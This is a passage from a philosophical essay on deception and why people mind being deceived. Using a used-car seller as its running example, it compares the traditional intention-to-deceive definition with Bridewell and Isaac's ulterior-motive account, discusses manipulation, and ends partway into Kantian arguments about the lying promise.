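# Why people care about being deceived: hidden goals and ulterior motives in deceptive speech

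## Deception and the hidden goal behind it

As a first approximation, deception is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. Philosophers have long argued over how to define it and when it is wrong, psychologists study how people practise it and react to it, and computer scientists have more recently asked what a machine would need to recognise it. All this work shares the question of how much of deception consists of the false belief and how much consists of the speaker's goal in causing it.

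A used-car seller tells a buyer, "These wheels are in great condition." Will Bridewell, a computer scientist, and Alistair Isaac, a philosopher, use this example in *Reasoning About Deceit*, a two-part essay on what an artificial agent would have to represent to detect deception. The buyer can tell very little from the words alone. The seller may be lying, in which case the wheels are probably bad. He may have no idea what condition they are in. The wheels may be fine, and he may be talking about them to keep the buyer's mind off the engine. Or he may believe what he says and be wrong.

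### Four ways to hear the same sentence

On the traditional definition, as *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends the other person to believe. Some philosophers reject the second requirement. They would call a witness a liar if he testified falsely for fear of a gangster's revenge, even if he expected nobody to believe him. Because the traditional definition depends on the speaker's belief and not on the facts, a lie can, oddly, be true. Suppose a seller tells a buyer that the wheels are good, thinking they are worn out, when in fact a mechanic replaced them yesterday. The seller has lied, but he hasn't deceived the buyer about the wheels, because deceiving someone, unlike lying to them, requires that they end up believing something false.

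A buyer who detects a lie about the wheels should conclude that they are poor and start to doubt whatever the seller says next. He may also want to confront the seller. *Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (Isaac and Bridewell, 2014) begins by distinguishing a liar, whom one might confront, from a speaker who sincerely believes something false and needs only gentle correction. If the seller is sincerely mistaken, the buyer can point at the worn wheels and expect him to change his mind.

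Neither response does much good if the seller never looked at the wheels. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit* (1988), defined bullshit as speech made without knowing or caring whether it is true. A buyer who hears it learns nothing about the wheels, so he should inspect them himself. Isaac and Bridewell see little value in trying to educate a bullshitter, who wants neither to learn the truth nor to hide it and is only keeping his story going. Pandering, which is closely related, is saying what the speaker thinks the listener wants to hear, whether or not it is true. A seller who praises the wheels because he notices that the buyer already loves the car is pandering, even if the wheels deserve the praise.

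That leaves the seller who tells the truth about the wheels in order to mislead, which is called paltering. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, suspect that it does more harm in total than lying because it is safer for the deceiver, who can always claim, if caught, that the listener misunderstood. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, give the example of a car that failed to start twice in the past year and needed a mechanic both times. A buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. An honest seller mentions the two failures, and a lying seller says there have never been any problems. A paltering seller says, truthfully, that the car drives very smoothly and started without trouble last week when it was five degrees below zero Fahrenheit. If the deception later comes to light, the seller will tend to insist that he told the truth and the buyer that he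 was misled, and both will have a point. The buyer looking at the wheels should respond to a palter by believing what he has heard about them and asking about something else.

So the buyer has at least three decisions to make: what to believe about the wheels, what to ask next, and whether to buy the car. The right choice in each depends on which seller he is facing. He can't determine that just by checking the seller's claim against the facts, because the seller may be paltering even if the wheels are good, or honestly mistaken if they are bad.

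### Norms, motives and other minds

To tell the sellers apart, the buyer needs some idea of how people normally talk. In the best-known account, the philosopher Paul Grice held that conversation is to some degree cooperative and that speakers normally follow four groups of rules, or maxims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises them in *Paul Grice*: say as much as the exchange requires and no more, try to say what is true, be relevant, and be clear. These maxims can conflict. For example, a seller who half remembers a car's service history must either say less than the buyer wants to know or say more than he has evidence for.

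Bridewell and Isaac call such default rules standing norms, and they add others, such as being polite. They treat the norms as a ranked list of goals, and speakers ordinarily try to satisfy as many of them at once as they can. A listener who takes the norms for granted can draw conclusions that go well beyond the literal words, and palterers exploit this. The buyer who asked about problems and heard about a cold-weather start was misled more by his assumption that the reply was relevant to his question than by anything in the reply.

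An ulterior motive is a goal that the speaker ranks above the standing norms. For the seller, the obvious candidate is selling the car. In everyday English "ulterior" suggests secrecy, but Isaac and Bridewell use it in a technical sense, for a goal that lies beyond the norms of conversation. They say only that such a goal will typically be hidden, and the car lot shows why they qualify the claim. Every buyer knows that the seller wants to sell, but can't see whether the seller is putting that goal above truthfulness in a particular sentence. A covert goal, by contrast, is one that the speaker keeps from the listener altogether. The seller would have one if the dealership had promised him a bonus for selling this particular car by Friday and he said nothing about it.

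The intention to deceive is narrower. It is the intention to make the listener believe something the speaker thinks is false. The lying seller has this intention about the wheels, and the paltering seller has it about the car as a whole. The bullshitting seller may not have it, at least about the wheels, because he has no belief about them to conceal. The intention to deceive is usually a means to something else, since hardly any seller wants a stranger to be wrong about wheels for its own sake.

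The buyer can't observe the seller's beliefs and goals, so he has to infer them. This requires what psychologists and philosophers call a theory of mind, the capacity to represent the beliefs and goals of others as different from one's own. To suspect a lie, the buyer must think that the wheels are bad, that the seller also believes they are bad, and that the seller wants him to believe they are good. In a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, Bridewell gave another example, in which a buyer remarks on a car's high mileage and the seller replies that high mileage means the car will last a long time. She may be lying or she may believe it, and if the buyer knows something about her motives, he can judge which is more likely. The inference is far from certain, because honest sellers also want to sell cars.

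Bridewell and Isaac argue that speech is deceptive because the speaker ranks some goal above the standing norms. The seller deceives because he has put selling the car ahead of being truthful. Whether he believes what he says determines only what kind of deception it is, and the intention to deceive is just one possible ulterior motive. This view departs from the first approximation above, in which the false belief was central, and anyone who thinks deception must aim at a false belief has reason to resist it.

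### Three questions that are easy to confuse

What deception is, what is bad about it, and how a listener detects it are separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying distinguishes problems of definition from moral problems and deals only with definition. The jurist Hugo Grotius, however, made a moral condition part of the definition. He held that a lie, strictly speaking, violates the hearer's right to judge freely, so a falsehood told to someone who lacks or has forfeited that right is not a lie. Critics find this definition too narrow, since it seems possible to lie to a would-be murderer, and too lenient, since relabelling a falsehood can put it beyond criticism. Even philosophers who think every lie has something wrong with it mostly leave the wrongness out of the definition.

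Bridewell and Isaac also don't treat "deception" as a term of blame. Isaac told Gizmodo that once one stops using the word that way, socially useful examples are everywhere, such as praising a colleague's haircut whatever one thinks of it. Their thesis therefore can't explain by itself why the deceived buyer has a complaint and the colleague doesn't. Someone could accept the thesis and still hold that the harm of deception consists entirely in the false beliefs it leaves behind, or reject it as a definition and still think that the hidden goal is exactly what people resent.

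Detection can also be separated from the other two. A buyer who measures the wear on the wheels can find out that the seller's statement is false without considering motives, although he won't yet know whether the seller lied or was mistaken. How much more a listener needs to know depends on what he has to do next. Isaac and Bridewell describe a patient with a severe headache who asks for Vicodin, a painkiller that contains an addictive narcotic. On their account, an emergency doctor mainly has to work out whether the patient is being direct or has an unstated agenda. A general practitioner may need to know which agenda it is, because an addicted patient needs treatment, unlike one who plans to resell the pills.

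Sometimes nobody can identify the motive. Bridewell and Isaac (2011), in *Recognizing Deception*, discuss parents or carers who invent a child's illness and press doctors for tests and operations, often for reasons that remain a mystery. A doctor who realises that some ulterior motive is at work may still know enough to stop ordering procedures. Evidence that people can infer that a motive exists is therefore not evidence that they can infer what it is.

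### Why people mind

Suppose the buyer pays, drives home, and discovers that the wheels are close to failing. He is angry, and there are at least four things he might be angry about.

One of the buyer's complaints is that he held a false belief and acted on it. He paid too much, and he drove home on dangerous wheels. Schauer and Zeckhauser note that the law sometimes treats this kind of damage as sufficient for liability, since the common law of libel and parts of securities, consumer-protection, and food and drug law cover false statements made with no intent to deceive. But a seller who was honestly mistaken would have left the buyer with the same belief and the same repair bill. If the buyer would feel differently about that seller, as most people presumably would, the false belief can't be his whole complaint.

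The buyer may mind that the seller used him for a purpose he could not see. He thought he was gathering facts to make his own decision, while the seller was choosing facts, or making them up, to get the decision the seller wanted. Schauer and Zeckhauser mention, alongside its rivals, the old idea that lying is wrong because it takes away the victim's ability to choose. This explanation separates the liar from someone who makes an honest mistake, and it extends to the palterer. But the buyer knew from the start that the seller wanted a sale, so a defender of the explanation has to say what exactly was hidden.

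People may instead mind being deceived because it breaks their trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan thought that lying is essentially a breach of faith, because the liar tries to get his victim to rely on him. David Simpson described it as a kind of betrayal. If this is right, the injury should depend on how much trust the speaker invited. Almost nobody relies on a dealer who calls a car a "cream puff", and Schauer and Zeckhauser doubt that such talk is even mild paltering. The same lie about the same car would presumably hurt more coming from the buyer's brother. The view's implications for palters are less clear, since Chisholm and Feehan thought the breach of faith set lying apart from other kinds of deception.

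The last possibility is that people mind deception because of what it suggests about the speaker's future conduct. The buyer has learned that the seller will put a sale ahead of the truth, and the seller has the same reason to do so when they discuss the brakes or the warranty. An honest mistake about wheels would not give the buyer this reason for distrust. If future dealings were all that people minded about deception, their resentment should fade once they were sure they would never deal with the speaker again, but a sense of betrayal might well outlast the relationship.

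Arguments from cases and moral arguments help assess whether these reasons are distinct and which of them would justify a complaint. Formal models show what a listener could infer from a speaker's motives. Experiments on people examine which reasons actually matter to them and whether they can use motives to catch a lie. Studies of robots and AI systems extend both questions to speakers that are not human.

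## Does an ulterior motive define deceptive speech?

A definition of deceptive speech should cover the car seller who lies about the wheels, the one who praises wheels he has never looked at, and the one who misleads the buyer by telling the truth, but not the one who is honestly mistaken. Most philosophers have tried to define deceptive speech by the speaker's intention to cause a false belief. Bridewell and Isaac define it by how the speaker ranks his goals. Both definitions give the same answer for an ordinary liar, so we have to compare them on more unusual speakers, including some who don't want anyone to believe them.

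### Liars who don't expect belief

Under the traditional definition of lying, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the speaker must make a statement to another person, believe it is false, and intend that person to believe it. The traditional definition of deception doesn't require a statement. A householder who packs a bag as if for a holiday, hoping to catch a thief, can deceive the thief without speaking, but only if he meant to cause the thief's false belief and knew, or at least believed, that it was false.

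Thomas Carson, a philosopher who rejects the traditional definition of lying, imagines a student whom a dean accuses of cheating. The student did cheat, and he knows that the dean knows it. But the dean never punishes anyone who doesn't confess, so the student says he didn't cheat. He isn't trying to change the dean's mind, and he may even enjoy the fact that the dean knows. Philosophers call this a bald-faced lie. In Roy Sorensen's more comic example, an unwanted caller can hear a maestro playing the piano, and the maestro's servant tells her that he is only dusting the keys.

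In other cases the speaker does want to cause a false belief, but not the one the definition requires. Mickey and Danny think the FBI is listening to their phone call, and Mickey says, "The pick-up is at midnight tomorrow," to mislead the agents. He isn't addressing the agents, and he doesn't want Danny to believe him. In another case, a crime boss tells a henchman, whom he secretly takes for an informant, that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss doesn't expect the henchman to believe this, but wants him to think that the boss does. A defender of the tradition can extend the definition to both cases by allowing the false belief to be an eavesdropper's or to be about the speaker's own opinion.

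The bald-faced lie is harder to reconcile with the view that lying requires an intention to deceive. Some philosophers deny that the student is lying. Jennifer Lackey still holds that lying involves deception, but she counts concealing information as deceptive, though it's hard to see what the student conceals from a dean who already knows. Carson drops the requirement of an intention to deceive and says that a liar warrants, or guarantees, the truth of something he doesn't believe. Sorensen objects that nobody can guarantee a claim that both sides know to be false. He requires only that the liar assert what he doesn't believe.

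Mahon, in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*, traces part of this history to 1976, when John Morris replaced "statement" with "assertion" in the traditional definition of lying. Roderick Chisholm, Thomas Feehan, Charles Fried and others then argued that asserting something already invites the listener's trust, so the definition needs no separate intention to be believed. They still assumed that every lie is intended to deceive, an assumption that Carson, Sorensen and others later dropped. Don Fallis goes further in *Lying and Deception*, arguing that the traditional definition fails even for lies that are intended to deceive.

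### Ranking a goal above truthfulness

Isaac and Bridewell say they sidestep this debate. In their framework, every agent has beliefs and goals, including beliefs about what other agents believe and want. Some goals are "ethical goals", which a listener ascribes to everyone by default and which an ordinary goal can override. The 2014 paper explicitly includes only one ethical goal, Grice's maxim of truthfulness. They call it T, the goal of saying P only if one believes P.

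An ordinary goal X *defeats* T when the speaker ranks X above T. Isaac and Bridewell write this as defeat(X, T) and call any such X an ulterior motive. An ulterior motive permits the speaker to say things he doesn't believe whenever doing so serves that motive.

A speaker with this licence may never need to use it. A politician at a fundraising rally in Detroit says, "Michigan has beautiful trees." If he says it because he thinks the audience wants him to believe it, he is pandering, even if he does believe it. If he does, his remark satisfies T by accident. On this account, whether he was being deceptive depends on the ranking behind the remark, so comparing his words with his beliefs can't settle the question.

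The intention to deceive is one goal that can defeat T, and it usually serves another goal. In Isaac and Bridewell's running example, Pratt tells his coworker Jones that their colleague Smith got promoted by flattering the boss, though Pratt knows that Smith earned the promotion. Pratt wants Jones to believe the story, perhaps because a rivalry between Jones and Smith would help Pratt get promoted himself. Deceiving Jones and getting promoted are then both ulterior motives. If Jones notices only that Pratt is trying to mislead him, he has found one of them and has reason to look for the other.

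For Isaac and Bridewell, a speaker lies when he says something that contradicts what he believes and has a goal that defeats T. Neither condition concerns what the listener is supposed to believe. The student and Mickey are therefore both lying, because the student puts escaping punishment above truthfulness and Mickey puts misleading the agents above it. The student is lying even though the dean can see his motive, because the 2014 definition doesn't require the motive to be hidden.

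The table compares the two definitions, regardless of whether the attempt to deceive succeeds. Under the definition called "traditional" here, speech is deceptive if the speaker intends someone to believe something the speaker thinks is false.

| Kind of speech | Deceptive on the traditional definition? | Deceptive on the ulterior-motive definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lie: the seller thinks the wheels are worn and says they are good | Yes | Yes |
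| Bald-faced lie: the student denies cheating to a dean who knows | No, he isn't trying to change the dean's beliefs | Yes, he ranks escaping punishment above truthfulness |
| Bullshit: the seller praises wheels he has never looked at | Not about the wheels, though perhaps about how much he knows | Yes |
| Pandering: the seller praises the wheels because the buyer loves the car | Only if he thinks the praise false, or is faking his enthusiasm | Yes, even if he believes the praise |
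| Paltering: the seller praises good wheels to hide a bad engine | Yes, though he isn't lying | Yes, if the norms include relevance |
| Sincere error: the seller wrongly believes the wheels are good | No | No, unless he also has an ulterior motive |

The last entry needs its qualification because Isaac and Bridewell classify deceptive speech by what the speaker believes, not by whether it is true. They would call a seller a palterer if he mentions the wheels only to distract the buyer from the engine and believes what he says about them, even if he is wrong.

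The ulterior-motive definition seems to handle bullshit better than the traditional one. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Carson thinks Michael has deceived her, and it would be strange to excuse him because he had never formed an opinion. Carson deals with the case by loosening the traditional definition so that the deceiver need only lack the belief that what he says is true, an adjustment Isaac and Bridewell don't need.

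Isaac and Bridewell's verdict that the bald-faced lie is deceptive is harder to accept. The student plausibly lied, but it's much less plausible that he was being deceptive, since he fooled nobody and wasn't trying to. A definition of deceptive speech based on motives alone will include some speech that has nothing to do with anyone's false beliefs. Isaac and Bridewell can reply that they are sorting speech for a listener who has to decide how to respond, and that the dean is right to disregard the denial. But the dean could reach that conclusion from the facts of the case, without classifying the denial as deceptive.

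The 2014 version misses some cases of paltering. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers truthfully that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him last night. Suppose she chose her words carefully because she would never say anything she believed to be false. Then no goal of hers defeats T, so strictly speaking she has no ulterior motive, although she is plainly trying to deceive John. Isaac and Bridewell mention adding Grice's other maxims as future work, and in their later essay they rank goals against a set of standing norms that includes relevance. This solves the problem, because Mary has put hiding the date above answering the question, but it makes the definition depend on which norms are in the set.

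### Deceivers with nothing obvious to gain

If an ulterior motive defines deceptive speech, nobody should be able to deceive without one. In *On Lying*, Augustine described an apparent exception, the person who lies purely for the pleasure of lying and deceiving. This is one of the eight kinds of lie he distinguished. He condemned them all, from lies in the teaching of religion, which he thought the worst, to harmless lies that protect someone from bodily defilement.

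Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, describes a character similar to this liar. Larry answers people's questions with beautiful, believable inventions. He enjoys making them up and doesn't care how they affect anyone. Cohen considers this deception because Larry's listeners have every reason to expect the truth. Larry isn't lying on the traditional definition, since he doesn't intend anyone to believe him, but he is lying on the ulterior-motive definition, because he ranks the pleasure of invention above truthfulness. Augustine's liar also enjoys the deceiving, so he does intend to deceive, but he wants nothing further from it.

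The ulterior-motive definition gets these cases right, but only by making the motive condition easy to meet. If the enjoyment of lying counts as an ulterior motive, then nearly anyone who knowingly says something false has one, because people who act on purpose act for some reason. For outright falsehoods, the condition then excludes little more than slips of the tongue. Isaac and Bridewell's own classification supports this. If a speaker says the opposite of what he believes and has no ulterior motive, they classify him only as having misspoken.

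Carers who invent a child's illness raise a different difficulty. Isaac and Bridewell, who use the older name Munchausen by proxy, list this among the examples they can't yet fully characterise, and add that the carers lack access to their own motive. An observer has little evidence of a motive apart from the deception. If he infers the motive only from the fact that the carer is deceiving people, he can't then use it to explain what makes her speech deceptive.

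Her deeper motive is unknown, but she intends to make the doctors believe that the child is ill. Isaac and Bridewell count an intention to deceive as an ulterior motive in itself, so their definition applies to her. But it applies only because of that intention, which the traditional definition already relied on.

The polite lie is a more serious problem, and Bridewell and Isaac's two accounts treat it differently. In the later essay, Will asks his friend Alistair whether he is a great singer, and Alistair tells him he's the best. Will then auditions for *American Idol*, and the judges laugh at him. If Alistair normally shows good musical taste, Will can conclude that he was being polite. Bridewell and Isaac count politeness among the standing norms, so they describe Alistair as settling a conflict between two norms. They reserve "deception proper" for cases in which some other goal outranks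 the norms. In the 2014 framework, truthfulness is the only norm, so Alistair's wish to be a supportive friend would have outranked it like any other goal.

Alistair does seem to have deceived Will in the full sense. He wanted Will to believe something he thought false, and Will believed it and humiliated himself as a result. Some polite untruths aren't deceptive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a servant who tells a visitor, "Madam is not at home," may be using a code they both understand. But a husband who tells his wife that her new dress looks good, when he thinks it is ugly and too tight, does intend to deceive her, and Alistair likewise intended to deceive Will.

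Bridewell and Isaac don't seem to apply their own restriction consistently. Isaac used praising a colleague's haircut as an example of socially useful deception, and he and Bridewell put "white lies" in the title of a book chapter on why robots need to deceive. If white lies are deception, then on the later account a speaker can intentionally deceive someone without an ulterior motive.

### What makes something a norm

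The later account emphasizes the difference between a norm and a motive. To show how norms can drive an argument, Bridewell and Isaac describe two siblings, Andre and Iman, arguing at dinner about the crowd at the president's inauguration. Andre complains that the liberal media posted biased pictures. Iman says the numbers show that fewer people came than usual. Andre replies, "Those are your facts, not mine."

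Bridewell and Isaac suggest that Andre may be following norms about preserving entrenched beliefs and identifying with his political group. They say he is being rational if giving up those norms would disrupt his beliefs more than rejecting one apparent fact would. Iman may have an agenda too, and be citing the numbers to emphasise an official's weakness. On this account, the siblings are really disagreeing about norms, or about how to rank them, and more statistics won't help.

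But why does loyalty to a political group count as a norm, when wanting to sell a car counts as a motive? The 2014 paper defines a norm as a goal that listeners ascribe to everyone by default. Loyalty to Andre's side doesn't fit that definition, because Iman doesn't expect it of everyone and doesn't share it. Wanting to sell comes closer, at least on a car lot, where every buyer expects it of every seller.

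Isaac and Bridewell's treatment of a third version of the water-cooler conversation suggests another test. In this version, Pratt doesn't know why Smith was promoted and is ashamed of not knowing. He says it was flattery in order to draw out what Jones thinks. Isaac and Bridewell say that he has no ulterior motive, because he cares about the truth. Yet he has said something he doesn't believe in order to get what he wants, which is what a goal that defeats T would license him to do. They seem to exempt goals that serve the purpose of the conversation, which here is to find out what happened. That would be a sensible way to separate norms from motives, and it would classify the sale of a car correctly, but it would also make group loyalty an ulterior motive and Andre a deceiver.

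The speaker probably isn't deceiving Iman, and the simplest reason is that he believes what he says. If he privately accepted her numbers and denied them out of loyalty, he would be lying to her, whether political loyalty counts as a norm or as a motive. In this example, his belief determines whether he is being deceptive, which the ranking of his goals was meant to determine.

Carson's example of two hardened negotiators shows that whether speech counts as deceptive can depend on the list of norms. Each routinely says, "That is the highest I can go," when it isn't, and neither minds when the other does it. Carson thinks they aren't lying, because in that setting nobody guarantees the truth of such a claim. On the ulterior-motive definition, they are following the rules if bluffing about one's limit is a norm of bargaining. Otherwise, they are deceiving each other, even though neither is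 fooled.

### Honest words and a private purpose

An ulterior motive might also not be enough to make speech deceptive. The patient who asks for Vicodin in the emergency room may really be in severe pain and still plan to sell some of the pills. Isaac and Bridewell accept that, under their definition, he has an ulterior motive whether or not he says anything untrue.

Most people would probably agree that this patient is being deceptive, but that could be because he is relying on the doctor's false belief that he will take the pills himself. Testing the motive alone requires an example without that belief. Suppose another patient has a bad headache, describes it accurately, and will take every pill as prescribed. He wants the drug so much that he would have invented a headache if he hadn't had one. His goal defeats truthfulness, yet the doctor believes nothing false about his headache or what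 he will do with the pills.

It seems wrong to call what he said deceptive. The doctor would still want to know how he ranks his goals, so she can judge how far to trust him next time. So the ranking seems to be better evidence of a speaker's reliability than of whether a particular statement is deceptive.

Irony is also a problem. When Mark Antony tells the Roman crowd that Brutus is an honourable man, he says something he doesn't believe in order to convey the opposite. T forbids this if read literally, and his goal in saying it defeats T, yet he isn't deceiving the crowd. Fallis handles the case by changing the norm to cover what a speaker tries to communicate and not just the words he utters. Isaac and Bridewell could adopt the same change, and they need something like it to avoid classifying every ironist as deceptive.

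The ranking does help to show that an honest person with a private purpose is not a deceiver. Cohen describes Nicole, who needs a new shelf and is about to buy one when she remembers her neighbour. He used to be proud of his carpentry, but a stroke has left him with a minor disability that makes him feel worthless. She asks him for help with the shelf. He assumes, as she expects, that she came because she wanted help, but her real purpose is to help him.

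Cohen thinks it would be far-fetched to say Nicole deceived him, because she needed a shelf and said so. In his view, hiding an intention is deception only if the other person has a special claim to know it, because of a promise or a professional duty, for example. A general duty to disclose intentions would intrude too far on people's privacy and make it harder to help someone without hurting his self-respect.

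The traditional definition of deception has some difficulty with this case, since Cohen himself says that Nicole intentionally gave her neighbour a false belief about why she came. Under the ulterior-motive definition, she did not deceive her neighbour if she would not have asked for a shelf she didn't need, because then she never put kindness above truthfulness. If she would have made up the need for a shelf, she did deceive her neighbour, though her words and the neighbour's beliefs are the same either way. A hidden purpose is therefore not necessarily an ulterior motive in Isaac and Bridewell's sense, and discovering that someone had a private reason for speaking is not enough to show that they were deceptive.

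### Deception and manipulation

Cohen does think that Nicole manipulated her neighbour by playing on his pride and his soft spot for her. Manipulation is roughly influence other than force or open persuasion, and philosophers disagree about whether deception is a form of it. If deception were a kind of hidden manipulation, that would support the idea that a concealed goal is central to deception.

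Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville defended a view of this sort in 2019. They argued that in deception under uncertainty, the deceiver must manipulate the victim's response but need not give her a false premise. On their view, purposeful manipulation is deception if and only if it is covert. A double bluff helps show the appeal of this view. A traveller going to Pinsk truthfully tells a suspicious acquaintance where he is going, expecting the acquaintance to conclude that he is really going to Minsk. He succeeds by exploiting the way the acquaintance reasons.

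Cohen accepts that double bluffs are manipulative but denies that all deception is. In one of his counterexamples, a passerby asks Smith, a bad-tempered man waiting to cross the street, whether it leads to the market. Smith knows the answer, but giving it might lead to another question, so he says, "No clue!" Cohen argues that manipulators play with their victims, giving at least some attention to how the victim's mind works and fitting him into a scheme. Smith gives the passerby no attention and only wants to get rid of him. Cohen admits that the argument can't be decisive without a full theory of manipulation, which nobody has. Still, the example fits the way people usually talk about manipulation, as pulling strings and pushing buttons.

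Cohen applies the same reasoning to paltering, which is misleading someone with the truth. A liar can rely on the false statement itself to mislead, but a palterer has to plan how the listener will interpret a true one. Cohen suggests that if paltering is ever worse than lying, the reason may be that it adds manipulation to the deception.

Other philosophers have argued in the opposite direction, that all manipulation is deceptive. Radim Bělohrad reasons that manipulators always hide their real intentions, and that hiding them gives the victim a false belief about the manipulator's state of mind. Cohen rejects both steps. He uses Nicole's case as a counterexample to the second. His counterexample to the first is a mother who gets her way over something trivial by reminding her daughter how hard it was to bring her up. The reminder works even though the daughter sees exactly what her mother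 is doing.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, also denies that manipulation must be hidden. In an example he takes from Moti Gorin, a recovering alcoholic is competing with someone for a promotion. Her rival keeps offering her drinks and praising drunkenness, making no secret of wanting her to relapse. Klenk also argues more generally that whether someone acts manipulatively should depend on what he does, not on how alert his target is. If manipulation had to be successfully hidden, a salesman's flattery would not count as manipulation when the buyer saw through it. One could reply that manipulation requires only an attempt to hide the influence, but Klenk notes that some of the view's leading defenders reject this weaker version, and it wouldn't account for the rival, who hides nothing.

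Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses his method without caring whether it will show her any reasons she has to do so. He resembles Frankfurt's bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. But Klenk's manipulator may have no secret aim.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, adds the example of a child who nags his parents for ice cream and whose intention is obvious. Noggle's own theory is that manipulators try to get people to adopt faulty mental states, such as false beliefs or inappropriate emotions. On that theory, lying is a form of manipulation because it aims to produce a false belief, whether or not the liar has a hidden motive.

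Open guilt trips and nagging count against the claim that all manipulation is hidden. Krstić and Saville don't make that claim, since they allow for open manipulation that isn't deceptive. The Smith example does count against their view, because Smith deceives the passerby but, if Cohen is right, doesn't manipulate him.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about whether it matters how a false belief is caused. Cohen describes a drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe, falsely, that the blue pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Cohen calls this manipulation without deception, arguing that a pill's colour isn't a statement and so can't be false. But if the company chose the colour to produce this belief, anyone who defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief has a reason to call the company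 deceptive.

### Why people deceive and what makes it deception

In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), Krstić says he planned for years to analyse deception as a kind of manipulation, until arguments by Fallis and by Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte changed his mind. One reason he gives elsewhere is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of manipulation to build on. He now holds that something is deceptive if its function is to mislead and it does mislead. *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025) applies this idea to self-deception, which is paradoxical under the traditional definition because nobody can keep his own plan secret from himself.

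The functional theory of deception comes from biology. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* sometimes imitate the mating flash of another species and eat the males that respond. The females presumably don't intend the males to believe anything. Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, says that the flash is deceptive because its function is to mislead males. Misleading them gets the females food, which explains why they produce the flash. On this account, a flash or statement that misleads by mistake isn't deceptive, because it doesn't have that function.

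Krstić thinks people sometimes resemble the firefly. Career advisers tell struggling academics to act like calm, confident professionals in job interviews instead of being themselves. A candidate who follows this advice may think only about getting the job, but the behaviour works by giving the committee a false impression of him. Krstić concludes that the candidate can be deceptive without intending to mislead anyone. The ulterior-motive definition might miss this candidate, because he may never have considered whether he was putting the job above truthfulness.

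Critics could deny that the job candidate is deceptive. Krstić anticipates the charge that he is arguing in a circle, using such cases to support his theory and his theory to classify the cases. He replies that rival theories of animal deception would classify them the same way. This reply will satisfy those who already think that fireflies and job candidates deceive in the same sense, but defenders of the traditional definition reject that assumption.

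Krstić's distinction between the result of deception and its function is useful even without the firefly example. Suppose a swindler writes to a stranger that a distant uncle in Nigeria has left her a fortune, and asks her to wire him a transfer fee. He lies to get the money, but he could get it without deceiving her if she saw through the story and paid out of pity, and he could deceive her and get nothing if she believed him but had no money to send. For Krstić, the swindler's gain explains why he deceives, but the misleading is what makes it deception.

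For Bridewell and Isaac's thesis, this suggests that an ulterior motive usually explains deceptive speech rather than defining it. It also makes the case of the carer who invents a child's illness less puzzling. She deceives the doctors by getting them to believe that the child is sick, and they can be sure she deceived them even if neither they nor she ever finds out what she wanted from it.

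## The Kantian argument: being used for an end one cannot see

A hidden goal could matter morally even if it isn't what makes speech deceptive. The buyer who drives home on failing wheels may feel that the seller used him for a purpose he couldn't see. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, gave the classic account of why being used this way would wrong him. Kant derived all moral duties from one principle, the categorical imperative. One version of it, the Formula of Humanity, requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and others, always as an end and never merely as a means.

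The word "merely" matters because, as Christine Korsgaard points out in *What's Wrong With Lying?*, people use each other as means all the time. A shopper uses the grocery clerk, and a traveller uses the friend who drives her to the airport. Korsgaard sees nothing wrong with this as long as people respect each other's autonomy, meaning their capacity to decide for themselves what to think and do.

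### The lying promise

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, gives the example of a man who needs money and promises to repay a loan, knowing that he can't. Korsgaard retells the story with a loan of $50, due next week. In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The borrower can't repay the money, and he thinks the lender will refuse if she knows this.
2. He promises to repay her next week. She thinks she is helping to bring about a short loan, when in fact he will keep the money indefinitely.
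3. Nobody can agree to help bring about a result without knowing what it is and being able to refuse.
4. The lender doesn't know what the result will be, so she can't agree to it.
5. The borrower gets her to bring it about anyway, by saying whatever will make her hand over the money.
6. Anyone who gets a person to serve an end without giving her the chance to accept or reject it uses her merely as a means. The borrower therefore wrongs the lender.

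The fourth step is that the lender can't agree, which is different from her being unwilling to. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, takes Kant's phrase "cannot possibly" literally. If the test were what people are likely to object to, whether an act was wrong would depend on what happened to annoy them. Korsgaard imagines a thief who steals an object its owner was planning to give him. Both want the thief to have it, but he has still used the owner merely as a means.

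For Onora O'Neill, the problem with deception is that the other person can't consent to the deceiver's real plan, which works only while it stays obscure. The deceiver reveals some of his intentions to suggest a different plan, one the other person could agree to (O'Neill 1985, quoted at length in Kahn 2014, *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*). A robber's plan, by contrast, may be "brutally plain", and his victim understands it but can't refuse.

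Korsgaard imagines a lender who knows that the borrower's promise is false but wants him to have the money. If she tells him to forget the promise and take the cash, she is giving him a handout. If she says nothing, she is only pretending to accept his promise. Either way she hasn't accepted a false promise, so even she can't agree to the transaction he proposed.

This may look like a verbal trick, since she does knowingly give him the money. A distinction Kahn draws in a later paper, *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, makes it easier to defend. Whether the listener is able to consent is a separate question from whether the speaker is acting on a plan that gives her the chance. The well-informed lender knows all she needs to, but the borrower's plan depended on her not knowing it. O'Neill and Korsgaard both judge the speaker's plan, so on their view the borrower has acted wrongly even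 if the lender isn't fooled.

### Lies for the listener's own good

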